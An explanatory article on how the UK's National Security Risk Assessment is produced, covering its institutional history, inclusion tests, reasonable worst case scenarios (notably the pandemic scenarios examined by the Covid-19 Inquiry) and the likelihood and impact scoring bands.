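# How the UK's National Security Risk Assessment is made: reasonable worst case scenarios, scoring and the public register

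## What the assessment is, who produces it and how a risk gets in

The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is the UK government's classified assessment of the most serious acute risks to the country and its interests overseas. An acute risk is a discrete event that needs an emergency response, such as a flood, a terrorist attack or a failure of the electricity grid. The Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government, runs the process, but other departments supply most of the content. Since 2008 the government has also published a public version, the National Risk Register. The Cabinet Office published the latest, the *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026.

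The NSRA is a planning tool, not a forecast or a complete list of what could go wrong. Each risk has a risk owner, the department or agency that writes a reasonable worst case scenario for it and scores that scenario for likelihood and impact. The scenario describes the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely variations. The Cabinet Office uses all the scenarios to produce planning assumptions, such as the largest number of deaths or the longest loss of power that planners should prepare for. *Corporate Witness Statement of Roger Hargreaves* (Hargreaves, 2023), submitted to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, justifies this approach on the grounds that many different emergencies have the same consequences, and that preparing for those consequences gives more flexibility than preparing for each event separately. Hargreaves was then director of the Cabinet Office's crisis unit, and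 his statement is the fullest public account of how officials put the assessment together.

The NSRA's readers are government departments and Local Resilience Forums, the partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies that plan for emergencies in each police area of England and Wales. The Welsh Government also adapts the NSRA into its own classified register. Parts of the NSRA are classified as OFFICIAL, the lowest level of government classification, and other parts as SECRET. In 2019 the Cabinet Office marked as much of it as it could OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, which restricts circulation but does not impose the handling rules for secrets, so that more people could use it. Outsiders know the internal method mainly through heavily redacted extracts that the Covid-19 Inquiry released. The released list of 2019 scenarios shows four entries, all diseases of people or animals, and the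 rest are redacted.

### Two assessments become one

Until 2019 there were two classified assessments. The older one, the National Risk Assessment (NRA), covered domestic emergencies over the next five years. The first NSRA followed in 2010. According to the UK Government's *Fact Sheet 2*, officials took the NRA's approach, extended it to twenty years and added overseas events. Ministers on the National Security Council then sorted the risks into three priority tiers to inform that year's Strategic Defence and Security Review. The top tier had four risks: terrorism, cyber attack, an international military crisis, and a major accident or natural hazard such as severe coastal flooding or an influenza pandemic. A large conventional attack on the UK was in the third tier. The last separate NSRA came out in 2015 and the last NRA in 2016.

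The two series overlapped. Pandemic influenza, for example, appeared in both, on different timescales. The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) said that merging them would reduce duplication and allow, for the first time, a direct comparison of malicious risks (those someone intends to cause) with non-malicious ones, and of domestic risks with international ones. Officials also argued that risks cross borders and that a crisis abroad often becomes one at home.

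The merged assessment, however, looked only two years ahead, and the twenty-year view remained as an annex of papers on future trends.

The 2019 edition also acknowledged a problem with how likelihood was estimated. Owners of non-malicious risks mostly used historical records and models, while owners of malicious risks relied on intelligence and expert judgement. The intelligence method tended to shift malicious risks towards the likelier side of the matrix, the grid on which officials plot likelihood against impact, even though confidence in those estimates was usually lower. This was a serious problem because the main purpose of the merger was to make the two kinds of risk comparable.

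Scenarios also varied in how specific they were. Where one scenario stood for a whole group of risks, it could hide the chance that some other member of the group would strike. The Cabinet Office gave animal disease as an example: the chance of the chosen scenario, such as foot and mouth disease, might be low, while the chance of at least one of the many other exotic diseases was much higher. And some risks did not come as events at all. Organised crime does harm every day, so owners had to write it up as a significant increase in activity, an awkward fit with a method built around emergencies. (Since the 2022 edition the government has assessed such chronic risks separately.)

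Heavy snow, storms, pandemic influenza and animal disease all changed position on the 2019 matrix because officials had changed the method, so readers could not assume that a move between editions reflected a change in the risk. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser co-signed a foreword urging recipients to focus on the planning that follows from a risk more than on its position on the matrix.

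The next edition was due in 2021 under the two-yearly schedule. The Cabinet Office finalised it in 2022 to allow time for an internal review of the method and for outside challenge, Hargreaves explained. Rules from 2019 may therefore not apply to later editions.

In January 2025 the government announced that it was replacing the two-yearly edition with what it calls a dynamic assessment, in which owners update risks as circumstances change. The updates still happen in rounds. In its July 2025 report on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the government described one round from earlier that year and another that began in June (UK Government, 2025). A year later the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), an implementation report on the plan of that name, described updates "on a rolling basis" and a fresh review of the method, with changes to follow from 2027.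 For users, the date an individual risk was last updated now matters more than the date of an edition.

### Who runs it in the Cabinet Office

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat was responsible for the assessment for most of this history. The government set it up in 2001, after fuel protests and widespread flooding, to prepare for major emergencies and learn from them. From 2010 it was part of the National Security Secretariat, the staff who serve the National Security Council.

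In July 2022 the Cabinet Office split the secretariat in two. The COBR Unit, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms where ministers meet in a crisis, stayed on the national security side and handled acute emergencies. The Resilience Directorate moved to the Economic and Domestic Secretariat and took on longer-term preparation, including for pandemics. Hargreaves gave this date and these duties, but the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Resilience Update 2023* (2023) puts the reorganisation in September 2022, possibly because one date marks the decision and the other its completion. In 2025 the Cabinet Office reunited the two as the COBR Directorate, which now leads on the whole resilience system.

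### From commission to ministers' agreement

The process is best documented for 2019. It began when the Cabinet Office asked departments to identify national security risks in their own policy areas. Departments' methods varied, but they usually consulted experts inside and outside government. To add a risk or substantially change an existing one, a department had to write a rationale and cite its evidence. This evidence could be a lesson from an exercise, new research, or signs that an attacker's capability had grown.

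Two bodies oversaw the work, and the devolved administrations could take part through both. The Risk Assessment Steering Group, a group of working-level officials chaired by the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, discussed each proposal. Members asked whether the scenario had consequences that no other risk in the NSRA already covered, and whether it was much more likely than others with similar consequences. They also considered where it would probably be placed on the matrix and what that would mean for contingency planning. The Risk Assessment Steering Board, made up mostly of departmental directors, sat above the group and supervised delivery.

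Once the parties had agreed the list, each risk went to an owner, whose abbreviation appeared in the risk's reference code. Pandemic influenza was R95-DHSC, after the Department of Health and Social Care, which also owned antimicrobial resistance and emerging infectious disease. A major outbreak of animal disease was R98-DEFRA, after the environment department. The owner wrote the scenario, then answered a spreadsheet of questions about its likelihood and effects, stating how confident it was in each answer. The secretariat could challenge the answers and turned them into scores. A digital platform, the Risk and Insight Navigator, is now replacing the spreadsheets, and owners will update their risks on it directly. The Cabinet Office expected the first users in other departments to join in July 2026.

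Risk owners chose whom to consult while writing, from their own chief scientific adviser to the companies that run critical infrastructure. The secretariat also convened expert review groups for the most cross-cutting risks. In 2019 there were at least ten of these groups, covering subjects such as cyber security, natural hazards, economics and behavioural science.

The government has since rebuilt this layer of expert advice as the NSRA Expert Advisory Programme, which aims to challenge the assumptions behind each assessment more openly. The UK Government reported that five panels were meeting by July 2025 and three more were due by early 2026. One panel deals only with people who are especially vulnerable in emergencies. Each panel now has an independent chair, which the government did not promise under the 2019 arrangements. The panels' effect is harder to judge, because the government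 gave no example in its 2025 or 2026 progress report of a panel altering an owner's score.

Next, the owning department signed off its risk information before sending it to the Cabinet Office. A Director General, a civil servant one rank below the permanent secretary who heads a department, did this on behalf of the Secretary of State and of the Accounting Officer, the official who answers to Parliament for the department's spending. The Cabinet Office then compiled the full assessment. Senior officials discussed the 2019 edition at the National Security Council (Officials), the Government Chief Scientific Adviser cleared it from a scientific point of view, and ministers on the council's sub-committee for threats, hazards, resilience and contingencies approved it by correspondence (known as "write round").

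### The 2019 tests for inclusion

Departments keep their own long risk registers, and most of the risks in them never reach the NSRA. In 2019 the Cabinet Office filtered these risks with four broad tests.

To be included, a scenario first had to be either an emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 or some other serious threat to national security. The Act, which is the law on emergency planning, covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. The merger made the second category important, because many of the international risks in the old NSRA would not obviously count as emergencies under the Act.

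A risk also had to be plausible within two years. For most risks, officials wanted evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance. An attack could be included without a numerical estimate if there was credible evidence that someone had both the intent and the capability to carry it out, and that the UK was vulnerable to it.

The 2014 and 2016 editions of the NRA set the floor at a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years, or about 1 in 100,000 a year if spread evenly. The 2019 floor looks looser mostly because it covers a shorter period. The 2019 method applied its figure to "the next year" in one passage and to "the next one to two years" in another. The floor was unchanged if the period was one year, and halved to about 1 in 200,000 a year if it was two.

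The 2019 text also misprints 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001%. The correct figure is 0.001%, or 0.00001 as a decimal. Anyone who used the printed percentage would have included risks up to a hundred times less likely than the Cabinet Office intended.

The impact test was softer. The harm had to be considerable and the response a major challenge, and a scenario that scored zero in several categories of harm was unlikely to qualify. Scenarios were also not supposed to duplicate each other. If two risks would have much the same consequences, officials preferred one generic scenario to cover both, and they could leave out the less likely risk.

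Risks that did not qualify for the assessment went onto a list of risks under review. Officials could put a risk there if it would not stretch central government, was too unlikely, was too similar to a more likely risk, was described too narrowly to assess, or had too little evidence behind it. One 2019 entry was a zoonotic vector-borne disease, an infection that insects or ticks can carry from animals to people. It was left out of that edition because departments were still writing the scenario.

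Leaving a risk out for lack of evidence is the hardest of these rules to defend, because a poorly understood risk may be the one that catches planners unprepared. The Cabinet Office argued that plans for common consequences also give some protection against events that nobody foresaw, but this is true only to the extent that those events resemble the ones in the assessment.

### Should departments own their risks?

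Ownership of a risk follows the UK's general division of responsibility for emergencies. The Cabinet Office's *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2011) describes a lead government department model, in which designated leads identify serious risks and make sure that arrangements for planning, response and recovery exist. The Cabinet Office chooses the leads. According to its document *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, it usually picks the department with the main policy responsibility for the risk and expertise in the area the risk would affect.

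There is a practical case for having the department responsible for managing a risk also assess it. The energy department, for example, knows the grid and its operators, and a central unit of generalists would have to consult it anyway. But a department's interests could bias its assessment in either direction, since a high score might help it win money or draw attention to thin preparations. In 2019 departments selected most of the experts they consulted while writing, and their own Directors General cleared the results. Independent chairs on the expert panels partly correct for this, but the first draft and its assumptions still come from the department.

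In July 2024 the Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the government abolish the lead department model for whole-system emergencies, which hit every sector at once, and give the Cabinet Office the lead in preparing for them. A pandemic fills hospitals, but it also closes schools and disrupts courts and borders, and the health department has no authority over most of that.

The UK Government agreed that whole-system risks need more direction from the centre, but rejected the proposed remedy. It said the bodies with day-to-day responsibility should continue to lead because they have the expertise and relationships, and that duplicating their work in the Cabinet Office would make it less clear who does what. It kept the existing model and made the Cabinet Office co-leader for each whole-system risk. In a national power cut, for example, the energy department would work with the system operator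 to restore supply, other departments would deal with the effects on their own sectors, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate the overall response. Each catastrophic risk now has an internal plan with indicative thresholds for moving to a Cabinet Office-led response.

Co-leadership applies to planning and response. The lead department still owns the risk and assesses it for the NSRA, as the Cabinet Office confirmed in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *The Little Amber Book Executive Summary*, which condenses the government's crisis management manual, describes the manual as focused on the response phase. The government also rejected the Inquiry's proposal for an independent statutory body on preparedness. It is setting up expert panels through the UK Resilience Academy, its training body, and ran a pilot in December 2025. These panels will examine how ready the country is for whole-system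 emergencies, while the separate NSRA panels review the risk assessments.

On 16 November 2026 a House of Lords committee called for a Chief Resilience Officer of permanent secretary rank and a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience (UK Parliament, *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks*, 2026). The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* criticises plans that deal with one emergency at a time when several could happen together or trigger each other. Assigning risks to single departments does not cause this problem on its own, but it does little to help.

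Ten days later, on 26 November, the Cabinet Office published the 79-page *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (2026) and withdrew its older guidance on the lead department's role. The government had first promised the document by the end of 2025 and then for autumn 2026. It covers the duties of lead departments, the departments that support them and the Cabinet Office, which leads in catastrophic whole-system emergencies. Its stated purpose is to give national arrangements a common baseline for "self-assessment and assurance", so departments will continue to assess at least some of their own work.

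## Writing the reasonable worst case scenario

Once a risk is on the list, its owner has to turn a broad heading such as "flooding" or "pandemic" into a description of a single event. In the 2019 method paper, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released, officials asked for a scenario that was challenging but plausible and supported by evidence such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. The definition is little changed in the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) and *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). A scenario must meet the minimum likelihood for inclusion, but above that threshold the owner has to judge what counts as plausible.

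Every risk gets a reasonable worst case scenario so that officials can compare risks fairly. If one risk owner described a typical event and another described a catastrophe, the positions of the two risks on the matrix would reflect those choices more than the risks themselves.

The scenario also has to be detailed enough for the owner to fill in the spreadsheet's fields for deaths, injuries, evacuations, economic cost and disruption to services such as transport and water. But it cannot be too specific, because it has to represent a whole type of risk.

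### What the owner has to decide

Scale, place and duration come first because they determine most of the harm. In the 2026 register's river flooding scenario, for example, a flood lasts two weeks in a large urban area and knocks out essential services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. The 2019 rules allowed owners to set a scenario in a particular place, such as London. The event could still happen elsewhere, but its likelihood and impact might differ, so planners in other areas could not simply copy the figures.

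The owner must also decide whether the scenario describes the damage if nobody intervenes or the damage that remains after a response. Both are useful to planners. The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), found that the assessments before the pandemic did not always make clear how much mitigation they assumed.

### The influenza pandemic on one page

The 2019 edition had a one-page summary of each risk, with the detailed assessments in annexes. The influenza page is one of the few that the public can read. It begins by describing a new flu virus, to which people have little or no immunity, that spreads across the world before scientists have fully identified it. In this scenario, up to half of the UK population falls ill, and up to 20% of people are off work in the peak weeks. The health service comes under very severe stress, and deaths start to overwhelm local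 arrangements for managing them. Elsewhere in the edition, officials told planners to expect one or more waves of around 15 weeks each, weeks or months apart.

A section on the capabilities a response would need follows the description. For influenza, these included disease surveillance, rapid scientific advice, stockpiles of countermeasures, plans for excess deaths and for a surge in demand for health and social care, and communication plans to encourage social distancing and good hygiene. The next section covers recovery. Health and social care would take months or even years to recover, and a new wave could interrupt recovery from the last one.

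Under "key uncertainties", the health department noted that nobody could know in advance what the virus would be like, or where and at what time of year it would emerge. Under "variations", it warned that a virus could be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, so a pandemic could be significantly worse than the scenario. The page also has a table of impact scores, lists of related risks and planning assumptions, and a small matrix on which a star marks the scenario and arrows can show the range of uncertainty.

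The "worst case" was a severe scenario that officials chose for planning and modelled on the 1918 pandemic. Its figure of 820,000 deaths was neither a best guess nor an upper limit, and the Cabinet Office told readers that milder pandemics were more likely.

### Two scenarios and the gap between them

Before Covid-19 the assessments had only two scenarios for outbreaks of infectious disease in people: pandemic influenza and an emerging infectious disease, meaning a new or newly recognised infection. Officials assumed the second would be dangerous but limited in spread. Hallett compared the two scenarios across three editions of the assessments.

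| Edition | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: casualties | Emerging infectious disease: deaths | Emerging infectious disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 50% of the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million (50%) | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million (50%) | 200 | 2,000 |

Casualties here are people who fall ill or suffer other non-fatal harm. Influenza deaths equal 2.5% of casualties in both the 2016 and 2019 scenarios, so the rise in deaths from 750,000 to 820,000 reflects a larger population figure, not a deadlier virus.

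The health department based the emerging disease scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that caused an outbreak in 2002 and 2003. In the 2019 edition, the pandemic influenza scenario had 4,100 times as many deaths as the emerging disease scenario. The assessment had no scenario between these two, and none in which a disease other than influenza became a pandemic. Covid-19 fell between the two scenarios because it came from the same family of viruses as SARS but spread on the scale of pandemic influenza.

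Officials chose this arrangement partly because experts across the Western world advised that influenza was the greatest large-scale health threat, and Hallett accepted that it still is. The Cabinet Office later explained that planners had also expected a plan for pandemic influenza to overlap considerably with a plan for any other disease that spreads easily through the air. They were partly right, because any severe respiratory pandemic fills hospitals and keeps staff at home.

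The overlap was much weaker for measures to stop the disease. The 2019 influenza page does not mention contact tracing, which means finding and following up people whom a patient may have infected. The emerging disease page lists contact tracing, quarantine facilities and protective equipment, but for an outbreak with 2,000 casualties. A planner who read both pages would have found no reason to build contact tracing for a whole country.

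The evidence for the smaller scenario was also weaker than its figures suggest. The Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, whose 2013 advice the health department used for the 2014 and 2016 editions, considered an emerging disease event likely but said it could not estimate how likely, or how large the impact would be. The department marked the 2019 version as low confidence and acknowledged that a different pathogen might not behave like earlier ones, but these doubts did not lead to a larger scenario.

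There also seems to have been no plan for the smaller scenario. From 2008 to 2019 the risk assessments repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for this plan but received only a 2003 interim plan from the Health Protection Agency and a 2014 internal Public Health England plan for MERS, another coronavirus disease. Hallett was not satisfied that a UK-wide plan had ever existed.

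Some witnesses told the Inquiry that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. Hallett rejected this, because SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could cause serious outbreaks. She called the lack of a scenario for a coronavirus pandemic a fundamental error by the health department and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat. The gap looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time, but Hallett criticised officials for not assessing the risk of some new pathogen reaching pandemic scale, not for failing to predict Covid-19.

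### Before or after countermeasures

The two disease scenarios also made opposite assumptions about the response. The influenza scenario left out countermeasures because, according to officials, their effect would depend on the nature of the virus and was difficult to predict. The emerging disease scenario assumed that basic contact tracing and other infection control measures would bring the outbreak under control. But the one-page summary of the same risk describes an airborne disease that spreads rapidly and makes contact tracing difficult.

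This undermined the comparison that the common format was meant to allow. The influenza figure was the harm before any response, while the emerging disease figure was the harm after a successful one, so the enormous difference between them came from both the viruses and the assumptions.

An estimate of unmitigated harm is still useful because planners can measure countermeasures against it, but in this case planning largely stopped at the estimate. Matt Hancock, Health Secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that the public register assumed large numbers of people would fall ill and did not mention action to prevent it. He called this a failure of "doctrine", and his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed. Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, "half" agreed. He said officials had not thought enough about how to stop a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19, but that it was also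 sensible to have a plan for when everything else failed. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist, attributed the failure to the largely unmitigated scenario.

Officials had heard this criticism long before 2020. In October 2013 Mark Walport, then Government Chief Scientific Adviser, wrote to the Prime Minister that departments used the National Risk Assessment fairly well to handle emergencies and clear up afterwards, but varied in how well they used it to make decisions about prevention. He raised it with the Cabinet Office twice more in 2014. The board overseeing the new assessment discussed it at its first meeting, in March 2017. Members thought that supporting decisions about prevention was admirable, but did not want this to make the document less agile. Hallett called this a missed opportunity.

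### One scenario or several

In her 2010 review of the UK's response to the 2009–10 swine flu pandemic, Dame Deirdre Hine recorded a different concern, that people might read a reasonable worst case as a prediction rather than as one scenario to plan against. Officials have repeated ever since that it is not a prediction, including in the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (July 2026).

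A caveat is little help if people leave it out when they summarise the risk. When Hancock became Health Secretary in 2018, a briefing put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3% a year, based on three pandemics in the twentieth century, and the reasonable worst case at 750,000 deaths. The 3% covered pandemics of any severity, while the 750,000 deaths were the estimate for a very severe one. A busy minister could easily have concluded that there was a 3% chance each year of 750,000 deaths.

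Hallett argued that using several scenarios, some milder and some more severe than the reasonable worst case, would lead to more sophisticated planning and a wider choice of responses. A range of scenarios is also harder to mistake for a forecast than a single one.

The Royal Academy of Engineering had already reached a similar conclusion. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat commissioned it in January 2021 to carry out the first external review of the NSRA's method. The reviewers studied the 2019 edition, interviewed risk owners in government and industry, and prepared 17 case studies of how other organisations handle risk. They submitted their report that September, and the Academy's *Building resilience* sets out the lessons for a wider audience.

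Several of the case studies concern scenarios. In one, National Grid's electricity system operator published four pathways for energy supply and demand up to 2050, which differed in how fast the country cut carbon and how much society changed. Decision-makers could look for investments they would be unlikely to regret in any of the four. The Academy recommended that the government generate a range of scenarios for each risk, to explore uncertainty and uncover needs that a single scenario would miss. Walport, Whitty, Edmunds and Patrick Vallance, who was Chief Scientific Adviser during the pandemic, supported the idea in their evidence to the Inquiry.

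Energy planning is only partly comparable, because the system operator was examining one industry in depth, while the Cabinet Office has to compare dozens of unrelated risks. The 2026 register has 87 standalone risks, so three scenarios for each would mean writing and scoring 261 scenarios.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat from 2016 to 2020, made a version of this argument to the Inquiry, saying that it was not reasonable to plan for everything that could happen. The system relied on good risk assessment to identify the capabilities the country needed, and on adapting them quickly when something unexpected happened. Even several scenarios for pandemics alone would have taken too many resources, and the secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity".

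Her point about capacity is persuasive for the full list of risks but much less so for pandemics. The government had ranked pandemic influenza as its most significant civil emergency risk since 2005, and the health department, not the secretariat, was responsible for writing the disease scenarios. Adding one scenario for a pandemic other than influenza would have filled the most serious part of the gap. Adapting capabilities is also a sound principle, but it requires a capability that already exists, and nobody had built large-scale contact tracing in response to the influenza scenario.

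### Broader scenarios since 2022

The 2022 edition replaced the influenza pandemic with a generic one. Its disease chapter, available as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Human, Animal and Plant Disease* (2024), describes a new pathogen with no assumed route of transmission. In this scenario, half the population falls ill. Of those, 4% (about 1.34 million people) need hospital care and 2.5% (about 840,000) die. The variations are a coronavirus, an enterovirus (from the family that includes polio) and a sexually transmitted infection.

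The share of people falling ill and the death rate are the same as in the 2016 and 2019 influenza scenarios, and the scenario still assumes that no intervention reduces transmission. Planning for hospital beds or mortuary space would therefore change little. The list of capabilities changed more, and now includes isolating suspected cases, contact tracing that can expand with the outbreak, rapid development of medical countermeasures, and plans for the social, educational and economic effects.

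The emerging disease scenario also changed, and owners now spell out its assumptions. Up to ten infected people arrive in the UK before border measures begin, and an outbreak of up to 2,000 cases follows. A quarter of the patients die, which implies about 500 deaths. Public health teams must trace up to 200,000 contacts, or 100 for every case, and the outbreak ends within two to six months. The scenario also states, as the earlier pair did not, that failed containment could lead to a pandemic, which is covered as a separate risk.

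Containment in this scenario depends on people showing visible symptoms by the time they can infect others. This was not true of Covid-19, which people could pass on before they felt ill. The assumption is reasonable for an outbreak that officials expect to contain, but planners should not carry it over to the pandemic scenario.

The 2022 edition also split the 2019 edition's single scenario for a major animal disease outbreak into separate ones for foot and mouth disease, avian influenza, African swine fever and African horse sickness, because each needs different planning. It also has plant health scenarios for the first time, one for the bacterium *Xylella fastidiosa* and one for *Agrilus planipennis*, a beetle that kills ash trees.

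The Cabinet Office published the 2022 pandemic figures in the public register in 2023. They were unchanged in the 2025 register, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*. The department calls the scenario a respiratory pandemic, although the 2022 version left the route of transmission open. By 2026 the Cabinet Office was using the term "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a future pandemic caused by an as yet unidentified pathogen. The pathogen has become more general since 2014, but the scenario still has up to 50% of the population falling ill. The true share could be higher or lower, according to the accompanying guide.

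### Recommendation 3 and the search for another method

Hallett welcomed the 2022 changes but thought more work was needed. Her third recommendation was that the UK and devolved governments stop relying on single reasonable worst case scenarios. She wanted them to assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk and to consider prevention and mitigation as well as consequences. She also wanted them to analyse how risks combine, how long-term risks interact with short-term ones, how each risk affects vulnerable people, and what the UK has the capacity to do.

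She also wanted assessments that reflect the circumstances of each nation. Scotland's only risk assessment before the pandemic, published in 2018, largely replaced the UK population figures with Scottish ones and did not separately analyse what might make people in Scotland more or less vulnerable.

The UK Government (2025) replied in January 2025 that it agreed planning should not depend on a single scenario. It said that Cabinet Office guidance already required departments to generate several scenarios, and that the NSRA presented them separately where they called for significantly different planning. But the government kept the single reasonable worst case as its benchmark for building general response capabilities. It promised to give variations more prominence and to state the assumptions behind each assessment more clearly and consistently.

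There is a good case for keeping a benchmark, because planners need one to decide how many beds or generators to pay for. It is less useful for choosing the kind of response, since two pandemics with equal death tolls can need very different measures. The government deals with this by leaving much of the detail to departments. The health department, for example, was preparing a response plan for respiratory diseases, with plans for other routes of transmission to follow.

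The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which handles infectious disease and other health threats, now uses a similar method to write its own reasonable worst case scenarios, which it publishes in its *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2026). The government had said that this work would explore a wider range of health hazards and include scenarios in which countermeasures reduce the harm. UKHSA calls the assessment a starting point that it will refine.

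In July 2025 the UK Government said it would begin a review of the NSRA's method late that year, partly to find ways to make variations and additional scenarios more prominent. Any changes are due from 2027.

The other project is a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering, which the government promised to carry out by 2026. It starts from the country's capabilities and examines how well they would cope with a broader range of scenarios, considering impact but not ranking risks by likelihood. Hallett had suggested something similar, in which officials would identify a risk, build the capabilities to meet it, and then recalculate the risk with those capabilities in place. If the UK could test, trace and isolate people on a large scale, for example, the same virus would probably do less harm, and the assessment should reflect that.

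By July 2025 work on the pilot had started, and the government was setting up a group of academics and industry experts to advise on its method. It does not appear to have published results from either the pilot or the review.

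## Scoring likelihood and impact

After writing a scenario, the risk owner estimates how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Each estimate leads to a score from 1 to 5, and the two scores determine the risk's position on the matrix.

The likelihood score represents the chance that the scenario happens at least once in a set period. No real flood or pandemic will match its scenario exactly. In *Confidence in risk assessments* (2019), Jonathan Rougier, a statistician who interned with the Cabinet Office's risk team, therefore interprets the score as the chance of an event at least as bad as the scenario.

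### Five bands and two time periods

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) matches the five scores to the probability yardstick, a set of standard phrases that intelligence analysts use to express how likely something is.

| Score | Chance in the period | Matching yardstick terms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 25% | five terms, from "unlikely" (25–35%) up to "almost certain" (95–100%) |
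| 4 | 5–25% | "highly unlikely", which covers the same range |
| 3 | 1–5% | the upper part of "remote chance" (0–5%) |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | a lower part of "remote chance" |
| 1 | under 0.2% | the lowest part of "remote chance" |

Each limit is five times the one below it. The top score starts at only 25% because, as the Cabinet Office explains, every risk in the assessment is fairly unlikely. A risk with a 30% chance therefore gets the highest likelihood score even though an analyst would call it "unlikely".

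The 2019 assessment judged the likelihood of every risk over two years. Since the 2022 edition, the period has been five years for non-malicious risks and two for malicious ones because, according to the Cabinet Office, malicious threats can change much faster.

The choice of period affects the score. If an event has the same chance p every year, and one year does not influence the next, the chance of at least one event in n years is P = 1 − (1 − p)^n. In 2018 officials told Matt Hancock that the yearly chance of a pandemic was 3%. Over five years that becomes 14.1%, which scores 4, the same score the Cabinet Office gives a "disease X" pandemic in 2026. But if a pandemic as bad as the one in 1918 came only once a century, the five-year chance would be 4.9%, which scores 3. So either officials expect the worst case slightly more often than that, or their estimate, like the 3%, includes milder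 pandemics.

A longer assessment period can raise a risk's score even when the hazard has not changed. On today's bands, an event with a 1 in 200 chance each year scores 2 over two years (just under 1%) and 3 over five years (2.5%). Because accidents are assessed over five years and attacks over two, a risk with a 2.5% yearly chance scores 4 if it is an accident (11.9%) but 3 if it is an attack (4.9%). In general, an attack has to be about two and a half times as likely as an accident in any one year to reach the same band.

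The Cabinet Office says the common scale allows "like-for-like comparison", but this is only roughly true because some likelihoods cover two years and others five. Officials could convert the two-year figures to five years only by assuming that the threat stays constant, an assumption the shorter period is meant to avoid.

### Two routes to a percentage

For natural hazards and accidents, owners mostly use records, models and expert analysis. For example, Iceland had 12 large explosive eruptions in the 289 years to 2018, from which Rougier calculates a yearly chance of 4.2%. That is about 19% over five years, which gives a likelihood score of 4. Volcanic eruption also scores 4 in the 2025 register, although the official scenario may not involve an eruption of the same size.

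Past attacks are a less reliable guide because attackers change their plans. For malicious risks, owners weigh the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of the target. In the method paper for the 2016 NRA, written before the merger and released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), hazards have a percentage likelihood and threats have a separate score for "plausibility", with both plotted on the same axis. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre agreed the scores for terrorists' intent and capability, and the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure usually agreed those for vulnerability.

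Owners now combine the three judgements into a percentage using the yardstick. The public registers do not give the formula, and the yardstick fits the scale poorly. Five of its seven terms fall within a single score, 5, so the distinctions between them make no difference to the matrix. Its lowest term, "remote chance", covers scores 1, 2 and 3, so somebody has to choose a more exact number to score the risk. Choosing the midpoint, 2.5%, would give every such risk a 3.

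That could be one reason malicious risks have drifted towards the likelier side of the matrix. The drift is still visible in 2025, when eight of the 11 terrorism entries, which include attacks on infrastructure, score 4 or 5 for likelihood, compared with only a few of the 30 accidents and system failures. This does not prove bias, since terrorist attacks may be more frequent than dam failures, and the two-year period lowers malicious scores. But confidence in these scores was typically lower in 2019, so small differences between them are a weaker basis for action.

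For some types of attack, past events can be used to estimate likelihood. Rougier counted about 11 vehicle-ramming attacks in western Europe in nine years, guessed that a third of them happen in the UK, and calculated a 33% chance of one in the UK each year. He presented this as a starting point for specialists to adjust. Anyone can check the count and dispute the one-third, which is much harder to do with a score for intent.

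Treating vulnerability as part of likelihood also affects where protective measures move a risk on the matrix. Stronger fences around a substation make a successful attack less likely, so the attack risk moves left. Flood barriers around the same substation may mainly limit the damage, so the flood risk moves down. Deterrence can similarly affect how a risk is ranked. In 2010, the UK Government gave low priority to a large conventional attack, perhaps partly because the armed forces deter one, so the low priority was not a reason to cut them.

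### Scoring the harm

Owners assess seven kinds of harm:

- **Human welfare:** deaths, illness, injury, and the need for evacuation and shelter.
- **Behaviour:** public outrage and changes in what people do.
- **Essential services:** disruption to services such as health care, energy, water, food, transport and schools.
- **Economy:** financial damage, including lost working hours.
- **Environment:** damage to the natural environment.
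- **Security:** effects on the police, armed forces, borders and criminal justice.
- **International order:** damage to the UK's foreign relations, to development work and to international law.

Risk owners score each of the seven kinds of impact from 0 to 5, according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm. They mainly count harm within the UK, even if the event happens abroad. They also collect written information on how the scenario would affect vulnerable groups, but they don't score it.

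The 2025 register gives thresholds for three measures.

| Measure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1–8 | 9–40 | 41–200 | 201–1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Casualties | 1–18 | 17–80 | 81–400 | 400–2,000 | over 2,000 |
| Economic cost | £ millions | tens of £ millions | hundreds of £ millions | £ billions | tens of £ billions |

(The casualty bands overlap at 17, 18 and 400, presumably by mistake.)

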